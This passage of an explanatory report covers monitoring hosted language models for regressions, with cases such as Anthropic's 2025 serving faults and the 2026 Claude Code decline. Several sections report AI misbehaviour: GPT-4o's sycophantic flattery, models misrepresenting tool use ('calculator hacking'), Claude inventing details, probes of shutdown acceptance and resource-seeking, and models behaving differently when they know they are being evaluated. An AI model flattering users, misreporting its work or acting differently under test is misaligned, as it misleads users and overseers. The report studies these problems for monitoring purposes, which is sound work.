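where the sum covers all *n* tokens that appeared in either period. If three tokens moved by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, *S* would be 0.2.

A permutation test shows whether that is more than chance. The program pools the old and new readings, then repeatedly shuffles them into two random groups and recalculates *S*. If only 1% of the shuffles give an *S* at least as large as the real one, chance is a poor explanation.

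Chauvin and colleagues tested log probability tracking on 290 deliberately altered versions of five small open models. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve, which is the chance that a changed model gets a higher statistic than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Log probability tracking scored 0.915, compared with 0.878 for a set of 100 algebra questions and 0.670 for Gao and colleagues' test. At GPT-4.1's prices, tracking log probabilities with one request an hour would cost $0.14 a year. Running the other tests hourly would cost $332 for the algebra questions and $146 for Gao and colleagues' prompts.

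They then sent hourly requests to 189 endpoints from 10 providers for more than four months in 2025. The program compared each set of 24 readings with the next 24. It reported a change only if *S* was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. An *S* of 1.0 means a typical token became 2.7 times more or less likely, so this rule ignores small changes.

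The program found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, and 34 of them affected open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Most of the monitored endpoints served such models, but the rate of suspected changes also differed between providers. OpenAI, xAI and Azure had 3, all to closed models, in 11.3 years of observation summed across their endpoints. The other seven providers had 34 in 31.5 years, slightly more than one per endpoint each year.

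Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The 37 changes in output are well supported, but their causes are mostly unknown.

The method requires log probabilities, which only 23% of the reachable endpoints returned on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers. It can also miss a change that doesn't affect the first token, such as an adjustment that makes replies end sooner.

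### Prompts on the border between two answers

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) presents B3IT, a method that removes the need for log probabilities. It uses border inputs, which are prompts where two or more tokens are almost exactly tied for most likely first output token.

The reason ties help lies in how temperature works. A model gives each token a score, *z*, and the odds between two tokens at temperature *T* are

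*p*₁ / *p*₂ = e^((*z*₁ − *z*₂) / *T*).

Suppose the scores are tied and a small update raises one of them by 0.02. At temperature 1, the split moves only from 50–50 to 50.5–49.5, but at temperature 0.01 it moves to 88–12. Chauvin and colleagues prove that as the temperature approaches zero, sensitivity to small changes grows without limit when the top scores are tied and falls to zero when one score is highest.

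Exact ties should almost never occur, but computers round the scores, and the batch effects shift them slightly. The choice between "Queens" and "New York City" in the Feynman test was a near-tie of this sort, 102 tokens into the reply. B3IT looks for ties at the first token instead. It sends thousands of very short prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeps those that give different first tokens. It then sends five of these 50 times each to record how often each first token usually appears, and three times each at every later check.

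The statistic is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between each token's old and new shares. If a prompt used to split evenly between two tokens and now gives the same token three times, the distance is 0.5. One such result is weak evidence of a change, because an unchanged model would give the same token three times in a quarter of checks. All five prompts would do so together by chance about once in 1,000 checks, or every six weeks with hourly checks. In their live test, Chauvin and colleagues therefore counted only changes that lasted at least four days.

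On altered versions of nine open models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. The best other method that used only the text of replies, an adapted version of Gao and colleagues' test, reached 0.88 and cost $67 a year. Chauvin and colleagues then checked 53 commercial endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Hourly checks would have cost an average of $0.52 a year per endpoint.

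One of the eight has a public explanation. On January 29, 2026, Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model twice the size. Chauvin notes in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* that the company had announced the change, but a customer who missed the announcement would have kept requesting the old name and received the new model.

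B3IT works less well with models that reason before they answer. On two endpoints, the provider hid the reasoning, so Chauvin and colleagues could not see the first token the model produced. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026), which identifies models by their one-word answers to requests such as "name a random number between 1 and 100", leaves out models with compulsory hidden reasoning for the same reason. This gap is serious for professional users because they often depend on reasoning models for their hardest work. Chauvin and colleagues also looked for border inputs only on cheap endpoints, and about a quarter of the 131 they searched had none that were easy to find.

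### Comparing the content of short replies

Border inputs are specific to one model, so a team may have to find new ones after each change. Stability Monitor, which Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) describe in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, uses the same prompts for every model. It sends 800 requests, each a few tokens long, and converts every reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together. For each prompt it then computes the energy distance:

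energy distance = 2 × (average distance between an old reply and a new one) − (average distance between two old replies) − (average distance between two new replies).

Suppose an embedding had only one number. The old replies are 0 half the time and 2 half the time, while the new ones are always 1. The average is 1 in both periods, so comparing averages would not reveal the change. But an old reply and a new one are always 1 apart, two old replies are 1 apart on average, and two new ones are identical. The energy distance is twice the first distance minus the other two, or 2 − 1 − 0 = 1, and because it is above zero, it reveals the change.

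Stability Monitor adds up the distances for all prompts and applies a permutation test. It repeats this every few hours and accumulates the evidence with a method related to the bets Li used to monitor a judge model. In controlled tests, it detected a different model, a new version, lower-precision weights and different serving software at the next check. It needed 18 checks to detect a cut in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

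Its results varied widely across commercial providers. In November 2025, Leshin and colleagues monitored several companies that served the same open model, Kimi-K2-0905-Instruct. They detected no changes at Moonshot, which made the model, but nearly every check at DeepInfra set off an alarm. An endpoint like DeepInfra's is never stable long enough to provide a baseline window, so the alarms show that the service is unstable but not when a regression began.

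### Probes of safety-related behavior

Kaplan's measure of disposition drift is closer to a canary test, because its questions have better and worse answers. It covers tendencies such as whether a model would accept being shut down or would seek more resources than its task requires. For each of these two, Kaplan wrote 30 questions and had another model paraphrase each one six ways. A classifier model labels the replies, and drift is the change in the percentage labeled aligned, meaning acceptable from a safety standpoint.

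Two samples of an unchanged model differed by 0.6 points on average on the resource questions. The smallest drift the instrument could usually detect on those questions was about 3 points for a model that gave the aligned answer 95% of the time, and 6.5 to 11 points for models that gave it less often. For a set of 35 harmful requests without paraphrases, it was 11 to 23 points.

Kaplan's main finding also affects the other probes. A Qwen model trained on medical advice that was three-quarters harmful seemed unharmed when it reasoned before answering. Its rate of aligned answers on the resource questions was only 1.2 points lower than after training on correct advice, but the gap was 30 points with reasoning switched off. Reasoning for 256 tokens was enough to hide most of the difference.

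B3IT turns reasoning off where it can because it needs the first token. It could therefore flag altered weights while an accounting agent that reasons at length still does its job well. If the accountants later shortened the agent's reasoning to save money, the damage might appear in their work, and they would probably blame the new setting. Kaplan tested only two small open models and changed them deliberately, so it is uncertain how often a provider's update causes damage that long reasoning hides.

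### A changed reply is not a regression

In December 2025, Stability Monitor flagged a change at Parasail, another provider. The company confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. A change of chips, like a change in batch size, can alter which of two nearly tied options a model picks. If the accounting team's provider made such a switch, a border prompt that used to give two answers might give only one. That would set off the alarm even if all 40 invoice cases came out as before, so the alarm would reflect a real change but be a false warning of regression.

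Larger differences in output need not mean worse work. Gao and colleagues found that the distance between pairs of endpoints explained only 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy on coding problems differed. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that their test can also give false results when two providers run the same model on different software. It also found that the test rarely detected lower-precision versions of smaller models, a change customers might well care about, although Gao and colleagues' own simulations had been more favorable.

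A deployed model's outputs may vary constantly for harmless reasons. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) collected the codes that OpenAI attached to replies to identify the configuration that produced them. Over two months, a pinned version of GPT-4o returned 37 different codes, and the most common one appeared on only 18.8% of replies. They argue that this much variation can defeat tests that identify a model by its outputs. Log probability tracking is probably more robust, since it compares each endpoint with its own usual variation and raised no alarms on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. But that test was in 2025, before Ristea and Mavroudis collected their data, and its strict threshold could have hidden small changes.

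Missing a regression is more dangerous than raising a false alarm. Endpoint tests, including these probes, would have missed ChatGPT's shortened thinking times. They would also have missed the harness faults in Claude Code in spring 2026, which did not affect the endpoint. A probe that sends the letter "x" would not have revealed the image-encoding bug in GPT-6 Sol, because the probe contains no image.

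Sending probes through the whole product would cover more of these layers but raise more alarms about harmless changes. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked models to pick from short lists of letters, numbers or colors and compared how often they chose each option. When a long neutral text came before the question, GPT-6 Sol's choices changed enough to fail all 100 checks, although the model was the same. A probe this sensitive would probably detect a new system prompt, but it would also flag an edit that improved the product.

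### Using a probe to trigger canary tasks

Chauvin and colleagues suggest that log probability tracking could run often, with its alarms triggering a fuller investigation. The accounting team would then run a probe every day, keep running its 40 invoice cases every Monday, and also rerun them whenever the probe raises an alarm.

The probe also makes the extra runs easier to interpret because it dates the change. The team can make a single comparison of results before and after that date, instead of watching weekly scores for a decline that could begin at any time. For a 5-point drop, the comparison takes 16 runs of each case before the change and 16 after. The last 16 Mondays already provide the earlier runs, so the team needs only 640 new ones, spread over the day.

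Suppose each run of a case costs $1, somewhat less than MarginLab's coding tasks. The probe could be Miao and colleagues' set of 250 requests, which costs 3.5 cents a day for GPT-6 Sol, with the endpoint's own earlier replies as the reference. If the probe leads to four rounds of extra runs a year, the plans compare as follows:

| Plan | Cost per year | Typical delay for a 5-point drop |
|---|---|---|
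| Cases every Monday | $2,080 | 55 days |
| Cases every day | $14,600 | 8 days |
| Cases every Monday, daily probe, extra runs after alarms | $4,650 | About 2 days if the probe detects the change, otherwise 55 |

The probe costs only $13 a year, but the extra runs make up more than half the cost of the combined plan, so false alarms could easily cancel the saving. At a 5% error rate, a daily probe would raise about 18 false alarms a year, and following up each one with 640 runs would cost nearly $12,000. The team should repeat the probe the next day before running any cases. If the errors are independent, two false alarms in a row would occur only about once a year.

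The combined plan's advantage depends on how many regressions the probe can detect. None of the monitoring studies measured this; they counted changes in output without checking whether anyone's work had suffered. The Monday runs have to continue because they are the only protection against faults that the probe misses. The team can cheaply catch some of these faults sooner by also running the cases whenever its agent software's version number changes, since a new version may alter the harness without affecting the endpoint.

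## How providers and deployers watch for regressions in production

The accounting team can look for a change only after it has reached the team's invoices. The provider usually knows about a change beforehand because its own engineers make it. It also has several chances to stop a bad one.

### One update on its way to users

Suppose a provider's engineers write a faster image encoder that blurs the small print in scanned tables. Scanned invoices make up one request in 10,000, and the new encoder cuts the model's success rate on them from 90% to 80%.

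The engineers start with benchmarks, which would reveal a broad loss of image understanding. But if a benchmark includes few scanned tables, its score will barely change when the model gets worse at reading them. Next, the company's employees use the new version in their own work. They often notice problems that nobody thought to test for, as long as the fault affects the kind of work they do. Software engineers upload few invoices, so they may miss a fault in how the model reads them.

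Some providers then use shadow traffic, sending copies of real requests to the new version without showing customers its replies. A million copies would include about 100 scanned invoices in layouts that suppliers use. Providers can quickly spot crashes, slow replies and malformed output, but not wrong amounts, because nobody has recorded the correct amounts for those invoices and the old and new replies would differ in wording even when the amounts matched. Agents are harder to shadow because the provider has to stop the copy at the first action that changes anything or simulate what follows.

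In a canary release, the new version answers real requests from perhaps 1% of users while automatic monitors compare its crashes, delays and refusals with those of the old version. This limits the damage from a severe fault, but the few people in that 1% who upload scanned invoices have no reason to suspect the encoder when an amount is wrong.

An A/B test randomly assigns users to the old or new version and compares measures such as the share of replies that get a thumbs-down. Suppose that share is normally 2% and rises to 2.001% because users give a thumbs-down to every additional failure on a scanned invoice. By the formula for comparing two periods, the provider would need about 3 billion replies in each group to detect the change reliably. Anyone who compared the two encoders on scanned invoices with known answers would need about 200 invoices for each encoder. The provider could run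 that comparison too, but it would have to think of testing scanned invoices separately and obtain the correct answers.

After the full release, the provider watches error rates, speed, feedback and complaints, and can roll back to the previous version if something looks wrong. A rollback is fast because engineers don't have to understand the fault first. But they need to know which change to undo, and finding it can take weeks when several faults overlap.

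### Three overlapping faults at Anthropic

In August and early September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's serving stack made some of Claude's answers worse. The dates below come from McAllister's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) and Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025).

| Fault | Models affected | Dates | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | Sonnet 4 | August 5 to September 4 | Some requests went to servers configured for much longer inputs |
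| Server settings | Opus 4 and 4.1; Sonnet 4 | August 25 to 28; August 25 to September 2 | Thai or Chinese characters in English replies, syntax errors in code |
| Compiler | Haiku 3.5, probably some of Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | August 26 to September 5; Opus 3 until September 12 | The most probable next token sometimes disappeared from the candidates |

The routing fault initially affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made the fault much more common, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16%. Routing was also "sticky", so once a conversation had reached a wrong server, its later messages tended to go there too. As a result, one user could have repeated problems while a colleague noticed nothing.

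About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message. Even at a misrouting rate of 0.8%, someone who opened 45 conversations would have had a 30% chance of at least one bad one. Misrouting was much rarer on other platforms, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud and staying below 0.0004% of requests on Google's. A team that ran its canary tasks through Amazon would therefore have learned almost nothing about the misrouting its programmers experienced in Claude Code.

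The compiler fault affected the step in which the software collects the most probable candidates before drawing a token. On Google's TPU chips, Anthropic used an approximate search for this step because it was faster, but for certain batch sizes the search returned completely wrong candidates. A workaround from December 2024 hid the problem until late August 2025, when engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause. The same prompt might work in one request and fail in the next, and even switching on debugging tools could change the fault's behavior.

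#### Why Anthropic's tests missed the faults

Anthropic ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance checks, and it released changes to small canary groups first. None of this revealed the decline that users were reporting. Part of the reason is dilution:

average drop = share of requests affected × drop on those requests.

If misrouting lowered the success rate on affected requests by 20 percentage points, the average across all requests fell by 0.16 points in early August and by 3.2 points in the worst hour. With a normal success rate of 80%, an evaluation needs about a million runs before the change and a million after it to detect a 0.16-point drop reliably. The drop on affected requests may also have been small on many tests because, according to Anthropic's postmortem, "Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Anthropic also did not run its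 quality evaluations continuously on the production systems, so its tests may seldom have passed through the faulty router.

Negative reports rose sharply on August 29, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's routine change. Each fault had its own symptoms and affected different platforms at different rates, so the reports seemed to contradict one another. Privacy rules also slowed the diagnosis. Engineers needed failing conversations to reproduce the faults, but the rules limit when they may look at conversations, especially ones that users have not submitted as feedback.

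Anthropic found the clearest fault the fastest. By August 30, according to another post by Willison, it had traced a 56.5-hour decline in Opus 4.1 to a rollout of serving software and reversed the rollout. The routing fault, by contrast, lasted 30 days. In its incident log, Anthropic thanked users for detailed reports that had helped it isolate the faults.

Anthropic responded with more sensitive evaluations, which it now runs continuously on production systems, and with better tools for investigating user reports without weakening users' privacy. It also added a release test for unexpected characters and replaced the approximate search with an exact one.

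The programmer Mike Hearn thought this leaned too heavily on evaluations. In a comment in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), he pointed to the apparent absence of unit tests, which check one small piece of software against a known result. This is a good objection because a correct search always returns the most probable token, so a single failure proves that something is broken. The same fault is harder to detect by evaluating whole answers, because the results are noisy. But a unit test would still have had to run under the conditions that triggered the fault, and those were hard to identify.

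### The GPT-4o update that passed its tests

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning excessively agreeable. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Dilution can't explain what happened, because the update reached everyone who used the model in ChatGPT.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update's offline evaluations, including those of behavior, generally looked good, and that the small group of users in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, though nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy and some were more concerned about tone. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but no release test measured sycophancy. The company gave more weight to the evaluation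 and A/B test results than to the testers' concerns, and released the update.

The user feedback was probably a weaker check than it appeared. The update had added a training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believes helped make the model more agreeable. OpenAI used the same kind of ratings to judge the result in the A/B test. If people rate flattery highly, training on their ratings produces more of it, and a test based on their ratings counts it as an improvement. In its first statement, which Willison quotes, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

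The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and ended the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use and feedback that its release process had missed a problem. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began a rollback that took about 24 hours.

OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and said it would treat behavior problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some updates early and announce even subtle changes. It is hard to decide how much unease among testers should block a launch. The testers were right in April, but OpenAI hasn't published how often testers had similar concerns about updates that turned out to be fine, so it's unclear how many good releases a rule based on those concerns would stop.

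### Replaying real conversations before release

A broader answer to the problem of unforeseen faults is to test a new model on what people actually ask. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe OpenAI's method, which resembles shadow traffic but uses stored conversations:

1. Draw a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations and remove identifying details.
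2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
3. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
4. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehavior, and use an AI grader to count the known kinds.
5. After release, apply the same grader to real traffic and compare the forecast with what happened.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as deceiving the user about tools. The median error of its forecasts was a factor of 1.5, so a behavior that occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies might get a forecast of 15 or of about 7. For behaviors whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts covers only some of these behaviors.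 For those, the difficult prompts predicted the direction correctly 54% of the time, compared with 92% for the replay.

For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues compared the replay with a much simpler forecast that every behavior would stay as common as it had been in the previous model. They found no evidence that the replay was more accurate on average. It was more accurate on 8 of the 11 behaviors that changed substantially, but on only 3 of the 9 that did not. The lack of an average advantage matters less for detecting regressions, because a forecast of no change can never predict one.

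The largest error, and a more worrying one, involved "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The replay predicted that GPT-5.4 would do this 1.7 times in 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4, as in an A/A test. The rates still differed from those in production, so the testing environment caused errors. With a perfect copy of the production environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

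Agent sessions are harder to copy faithfully because agents' tools depend on files and services that keep changing. Williams and colleagues had a second model simulate the tools' responses in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They gave it the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A third model then tried to pick the real session from each pair. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the second model lacked these resources and 49.5% of the time when it had them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. OpenAI has kept using the method, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) devotes a section to such forecasts.

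The study also found that, for the typical behavior, the rate varied more within one model's deployment than from one model to the next. Changes to the system prompt and shifts in what people asked may explain much of this variation. Whatever the cause, a check on release day measures only how a model behaves at the start of its deployment.

Replay is also hard for the model to tell from real use. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into tests and real use, it labeled as tests about 5% of the real conversations, about 5% of the replayed ones, and nearly all of the traditional evaluations. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that six models did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real situations. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling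 it what the test measured changed its success rate substantially, with correct and incorrect descriptions having opposite effects. The accounting team should therefore give its agent the same instructions for the 40 frozen cases as for live work, with no hint of what the cases check.

OpenAI's replays would probably not have included that team's work. The ChatGPT study excluded Enterprise customers, requests from customers' own programs, conversations with attached files, and users who do not let OpenAI train on their data. It also measured misbehavior rather than the quality of ordinary work, although OpenAI says the method could measure any property of a model. OpenAI does not expect to measure behaviors that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. Outsiders can run a less accurate version on public conversations. The average error was a factor of 2.44 with 100,000 public conversations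 from 2023 and 2024, compared with 1.75 for recent private data.

### What companies that build on hosted models can do

A deployer (a company that builds a product or process on somebody else's model) can't stop a provider's update. But it can choose when to adopt a new pinned version, and it controls its own instructions and tools. Anthropic writes on its engineering blog that teams without their own evaluations wait for complaints, reproduce each problem by hand, fix it and hope that nothing else got worse.

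Chishti and colleagues propose a stricter routine. The deployer writes a "production contract" that defines unacceptable breakage, such as invalid output that another program has to read. It then runs a regression suite several times, with test cases grouped by type of risk, and compares each group's results with the contract. If an update falls short, a "compatibility gate" blocks it until someone reviews it. The deployer can rewrite its prompt, change the workflow or switch to a fallback, and then test again.

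Their trial of 25 coding prompts supports keeping the groups separate. Across seven Claude models, database and login functions stayed stable, while tasks that required structured output often broke. One model wrapped its output in an extra layer of data, and another wrote JavaScript instead of Python.

The gate has two weaknesses. First, strict thresholds cause false alarms, as Chishti and colleagues recognize. If a model follows the required format 99.5% of the time, a gate that requires 100 correct outputs out of 100 will block it in 39% of runs, even though the model has not changed. Second, a gate works only when there is an update to block. When a provider changes its serving stack behind a pinned model name, the new behavior is already in production, and the test suite can detect it only at the next scheduled run.

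*Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank, screens changes to a customer service agent. AI-generated customers talk to the current agent and to each proposed replacement, and a simulator generates the results of the agent's tool calls, so the tests can't affect real cards or accounts. Nubank A/B tests a replacement with real customers only if it meets a criterion set in advance. Nubank used more than 16,000 simulated conversations to screen open-weight models. The model it chose then raised the share of sessions that customers completed without asking for a human by 8.82 percentage points, with no significant change in customer satisfaction.

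To check the simulator, Alcobaça and colleagues compared four earlier versions of the agent, using 1,000 real and 250 simulated conversations for each. The real and simulated scores correlated highly across versions. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because with only four points a correlation must exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant. The successful A/B tests are better evidence that the screening is useful, though they don't show how many good candidates it rejected. The simulation uses invented tool results, so it can't detect faults in the bank's own systems.

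The accounting team can adopt new versions in stages without a simulator. When its provider announces a retirement date for the old model, the team can run a paired comparison, putting the 40 cases through the old and new models on the same days, and then move one supplier group at a time to the new model. It should start early, because it can't switch back if the score drops after the old model is retired.

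US guidance and EU law call for monitoring AI systems but do not prescribe a method or specify how small a decline the monitoring must be able to detect. The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls for organizations to monitor AI systems in production and to plan for user feedback, incidents and changes. The EU's AI Act legally requires monitoring for systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. Providers of these systems must collect and analyze performance data throughout the system's life, and organizations that use the systems must monitor how they operate. An agent that matches supplier invoices would not normally be classed as high-risk.

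### What a recurring workflow adds

Providers handle enormous numbers of requests but rarely learn whether an answer was correct. An accounting team that uses a model to match invoices handles far fewer and usually does find out, though it may take weeks. A wrongly matched invoice can look fine until the supplier calls about a missing payment. The team's records will then show the error, but A/B tests that rely on immediate reactions, such as a thumbs-up, will miss it.

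The team can also read its own transcripts, whereas Anthropic's engineers often could not read users' transcripts in 2025. If a frozen case passed all summer and now fails, the team can remove anything confidential and send the provider the input, both outputs, the model name and the times. The provider can investigate this much more easily than a complaint that Claude seems worse, and without looking at anyone else's conversations.

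Still, one team's weekly test would probably have missed the routing fault. When the fault affected 0.8% of requests, it would have reached one of the team's 40 cases about every three weeks, with each case run as a separate conversation. If the share was 16% when the team ran its cases on Monday, September 1, about six would have gone to the wrong servers. If half of those that normally passed had failed, the score would have fallen from 32 to between 29 and 30, well within the usual variation. Anthropic had fixed the routing by the following Monday.

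The stray characters would have been easier to catch. If each case takes ten replies and the fault corrupted one reply in 1,000, the team had a 33% chance of seeing at least one corrupted reply on a given Monday. A simple program can search the replies for Thai or Chinese script with very little computation. Because the invoices being reconciled are in English, a single match would justify an investigation that day.

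## The Claude Code decline of spring 2026, seen from users' own work

On April 2, 2026, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in AMD's AI group, complained on GitHub that Claude Code could no longer be trusted with complex engineering. Many programmers felt the same, but Laurenzo attached an analysis of two months of logs. Three weeks later, Anthropic confirmed that three of its changes had made Claude Code worse. This case is the closest to a real test of the early-warning proposal, because the evidence came from work that somebody was doing anyway, and Anthropic later disclosed what it had changed and when.

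### One engineer's logs

*Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) analyzes 6,852 session files from January 30 to April 1. The files contain 234,760 tool calls, such as reading a file or running a test, and 17,871 thinking blocks, passages of reasoning that Claude writes before it acts.

The audited logs belonged to Ben Vanik, an engineer working on a compiler called IREE, so the audit covers one engineer's sessions rather than a whole department's. Laurenzo filed the complaint and Vanik analyzed the data, according to Agent Hypervisor's *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026). *The Claude Code Nerf* (2026), a commentary on the affair, incorrectly describes Laurenzo auditing the logs on her own machine.

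Claude Opus 4.6, the model Vanik was complaining about, wrote the report from those logs. Some programmers dismissed the report for that reason. Their objection is stronger against its explanations than against its counts, since anyone with the logs could count file reads with a short script. Still, some of the numbers are inconsistent. The report gives a total of 173 for one measure, but its breakdown by category adds up to 149 and its daily figures to 176.

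Claw Times quotes Laurenzo as calling the setting a "very consistent, high complexity work environment". The work was consistently low-level programming under the same long list of written conventions, but the amount increased. In February, Vanik ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of the compiler. In early March, encouraged by the results, Vanik moved to between five and more than ten sessions at a time across ten projects.

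### What the logs measured

| Measure | Jan 30–Feb 12 | Feb 13–Mar 7 | Mar 8–23 | Mar 24–Apr 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File reads per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 | – |
| Edits to files not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% | – |
| Whole-file rewrites, as a share of changes | 4.9% | – | 10.0% | 11.1% |
| Reversals such as "oh wait", per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 | 26.6 |
| Interruptions by the user, per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 | 11.4 |

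The first two rows measure preparation. Before changing a function, an engineer normally reads the file, the code that uses the function, and the tests. Claude Code worked much like this in early February, but by mid-March a third of its edits were to files it had not recently read. Vanik saw it insert new code between a function and the comment describing it, a mistake that is easy to make without reading the file. Rewriting a whole file is faster than making a small edit but less precise. A reversal is when Claude contradicts itself in its visible output, and an interruption is when the user stops it in the middle of a mistake.

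The most quoted figure comes from a stop hook, a script that Claude Code runs whenever the agent tries to finish. Vanik's script checked the agent's last message for more than 30 phrases, such as "good stopping point" and "should I continue", and sent the agent back to work if it found one. This happened 173 times in the 17 days after March 8, and never before that.

The zero is a weak baseline because Vanik added each phrase after a specific incident, so the list fits the behavior that was annoying in March. A list based on February's annoyances would probably have produced more matches in February. The daily count also varied widely, with no matches listed from March 9 to 13 and 43 on March 18.

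The file-read baseline is also based on little data. Judging from the audit's percentages, Claude Code made only about 1,160 edits before February 13, compared with about 14,400 in the next 23 days. The early interruption rate is based on roughly 15 interruptions. The "good" period probably covers two models, since Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on February 5, according to Quesma's *BinaryAudit/claude-opus-4.6*.

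### Cherny's reply

Vanik believed that Anthropic had cut Claude's reasoning to save computing power and then hidden the reasoning so that nobody would notice. Thinking did disappear from the logs between March 5 and 12. The audit estimated its length afterward from the signature, a code attached to each thinking block that tends to be longer when the thinking is longer. In 7,146 blocks where both were visible, the correlation between their lengths was 0.97. By this estimate, the median block shrank from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 in late February.

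Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied on GitHub and Hacker News (as bcherny) on April 6 that hiding the thinking only changed the display and did not affect how much Claude reasoned. But Anthropic had also changed two default settings that control reasoning. On February 9, it made Opus 4.6 use adaptive thinking by default, which lets the model decide how long to reason at each step. On March 3, by Cherny's account, it lowered the default effort from high to medium.

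The audit's own numbers support Cherny on the first point. The estimated median was 560 characters on March 1–5, when nearly all thinking was still visible, and 600 after all of it was hidden. If Anthropic had used the display change to hide a further cut, the estimate should have fallen.

Vanik's claim that Anthropic rationed thinking by load does not hold up either. In the audit, signature length varied 2.6-fold by hour of the day before the thinking disappeared and 8.8-fold afterward. But the larger figure depends on 13 blocks written around 1 a.m. Without that hour and another with only 50 blocks, the later range is also 2.6-fold. Anthropic told Axios that it had changed the default reasoning level, but not because of limits on computing power (*Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users*, 2026).

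A third claim is that requests to the model rose 80-fold between February and March partly because of the decline, as Claude made mistakes and had to redo its work. The February log lists 5,608 prompts but only 1,498 requests. If every prompt needs at least one request, some February data must be missing. Vanik also ran more sessions in March, which accounts for part of the increase.

The remaining findings are still substantial. Starting in February, Claude Code read less before it edited, and its reasoning probably became shorter. Adaptive thinking is a plausible cause, because it was introduced at about that time and Cherny agreed that it would have affected the measurement. The effort change came too late to explain what happened in February.

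Later in the same discussion, Cherny found more direct evidence in five transcripts from another user. Those sessions had requested high effort throughout, so the default effort level did not cause the errors. Claude had produced no reasoning on the turns where it invented details, such as a version number, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. The user had picked these sessions because they went badly, so they don't indicate how common the problem was, but they support Vanik's broader belief that Claude did worse work when it reasoned less.

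The cause of the short reasoning in March is harder to settle. Vanik wrote in the discussion that the sessions ran at maximum effort with adaptive thinking switched off. If those settings were in place all month, neither of Cherny's changes should have affected the sessions. Subagents, the helpers that Claude Code starts for parts of a job, may be an exception. Another user said the effort setting did not reach them, and they made 26% of Vanik's requests in March.

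### Anthropic's explanation

On April 23, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* named three changes to the harness. They affected Claude Code and two related products, but not customers who called the models directly through Anthropic's endpoint.

Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort for Opus 4.6 to medium from March 4 to April 7, because at high effort the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. Cherny had dated the change to March 3. Internal tests had shown "slightly lower intelligence" for a large gain in speed, so Anthropic knew about the loss but misjudged how much users would mind. A message in the program announced the change, but most users stayed on medium.

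The repair reached some customers later than the postmortem's dates suggest. According to its April 7 release notes, Anthropic restored high effort as the default only for business plans and customers who pay by usage. On April 8, *Claude Code Digest* (2026) still listed medium as the default for the individual Pro and Max plans. Customers on those plans did not get the high default back until April 22, according to claudekit's *Claude Code 2.1.117* (2026).

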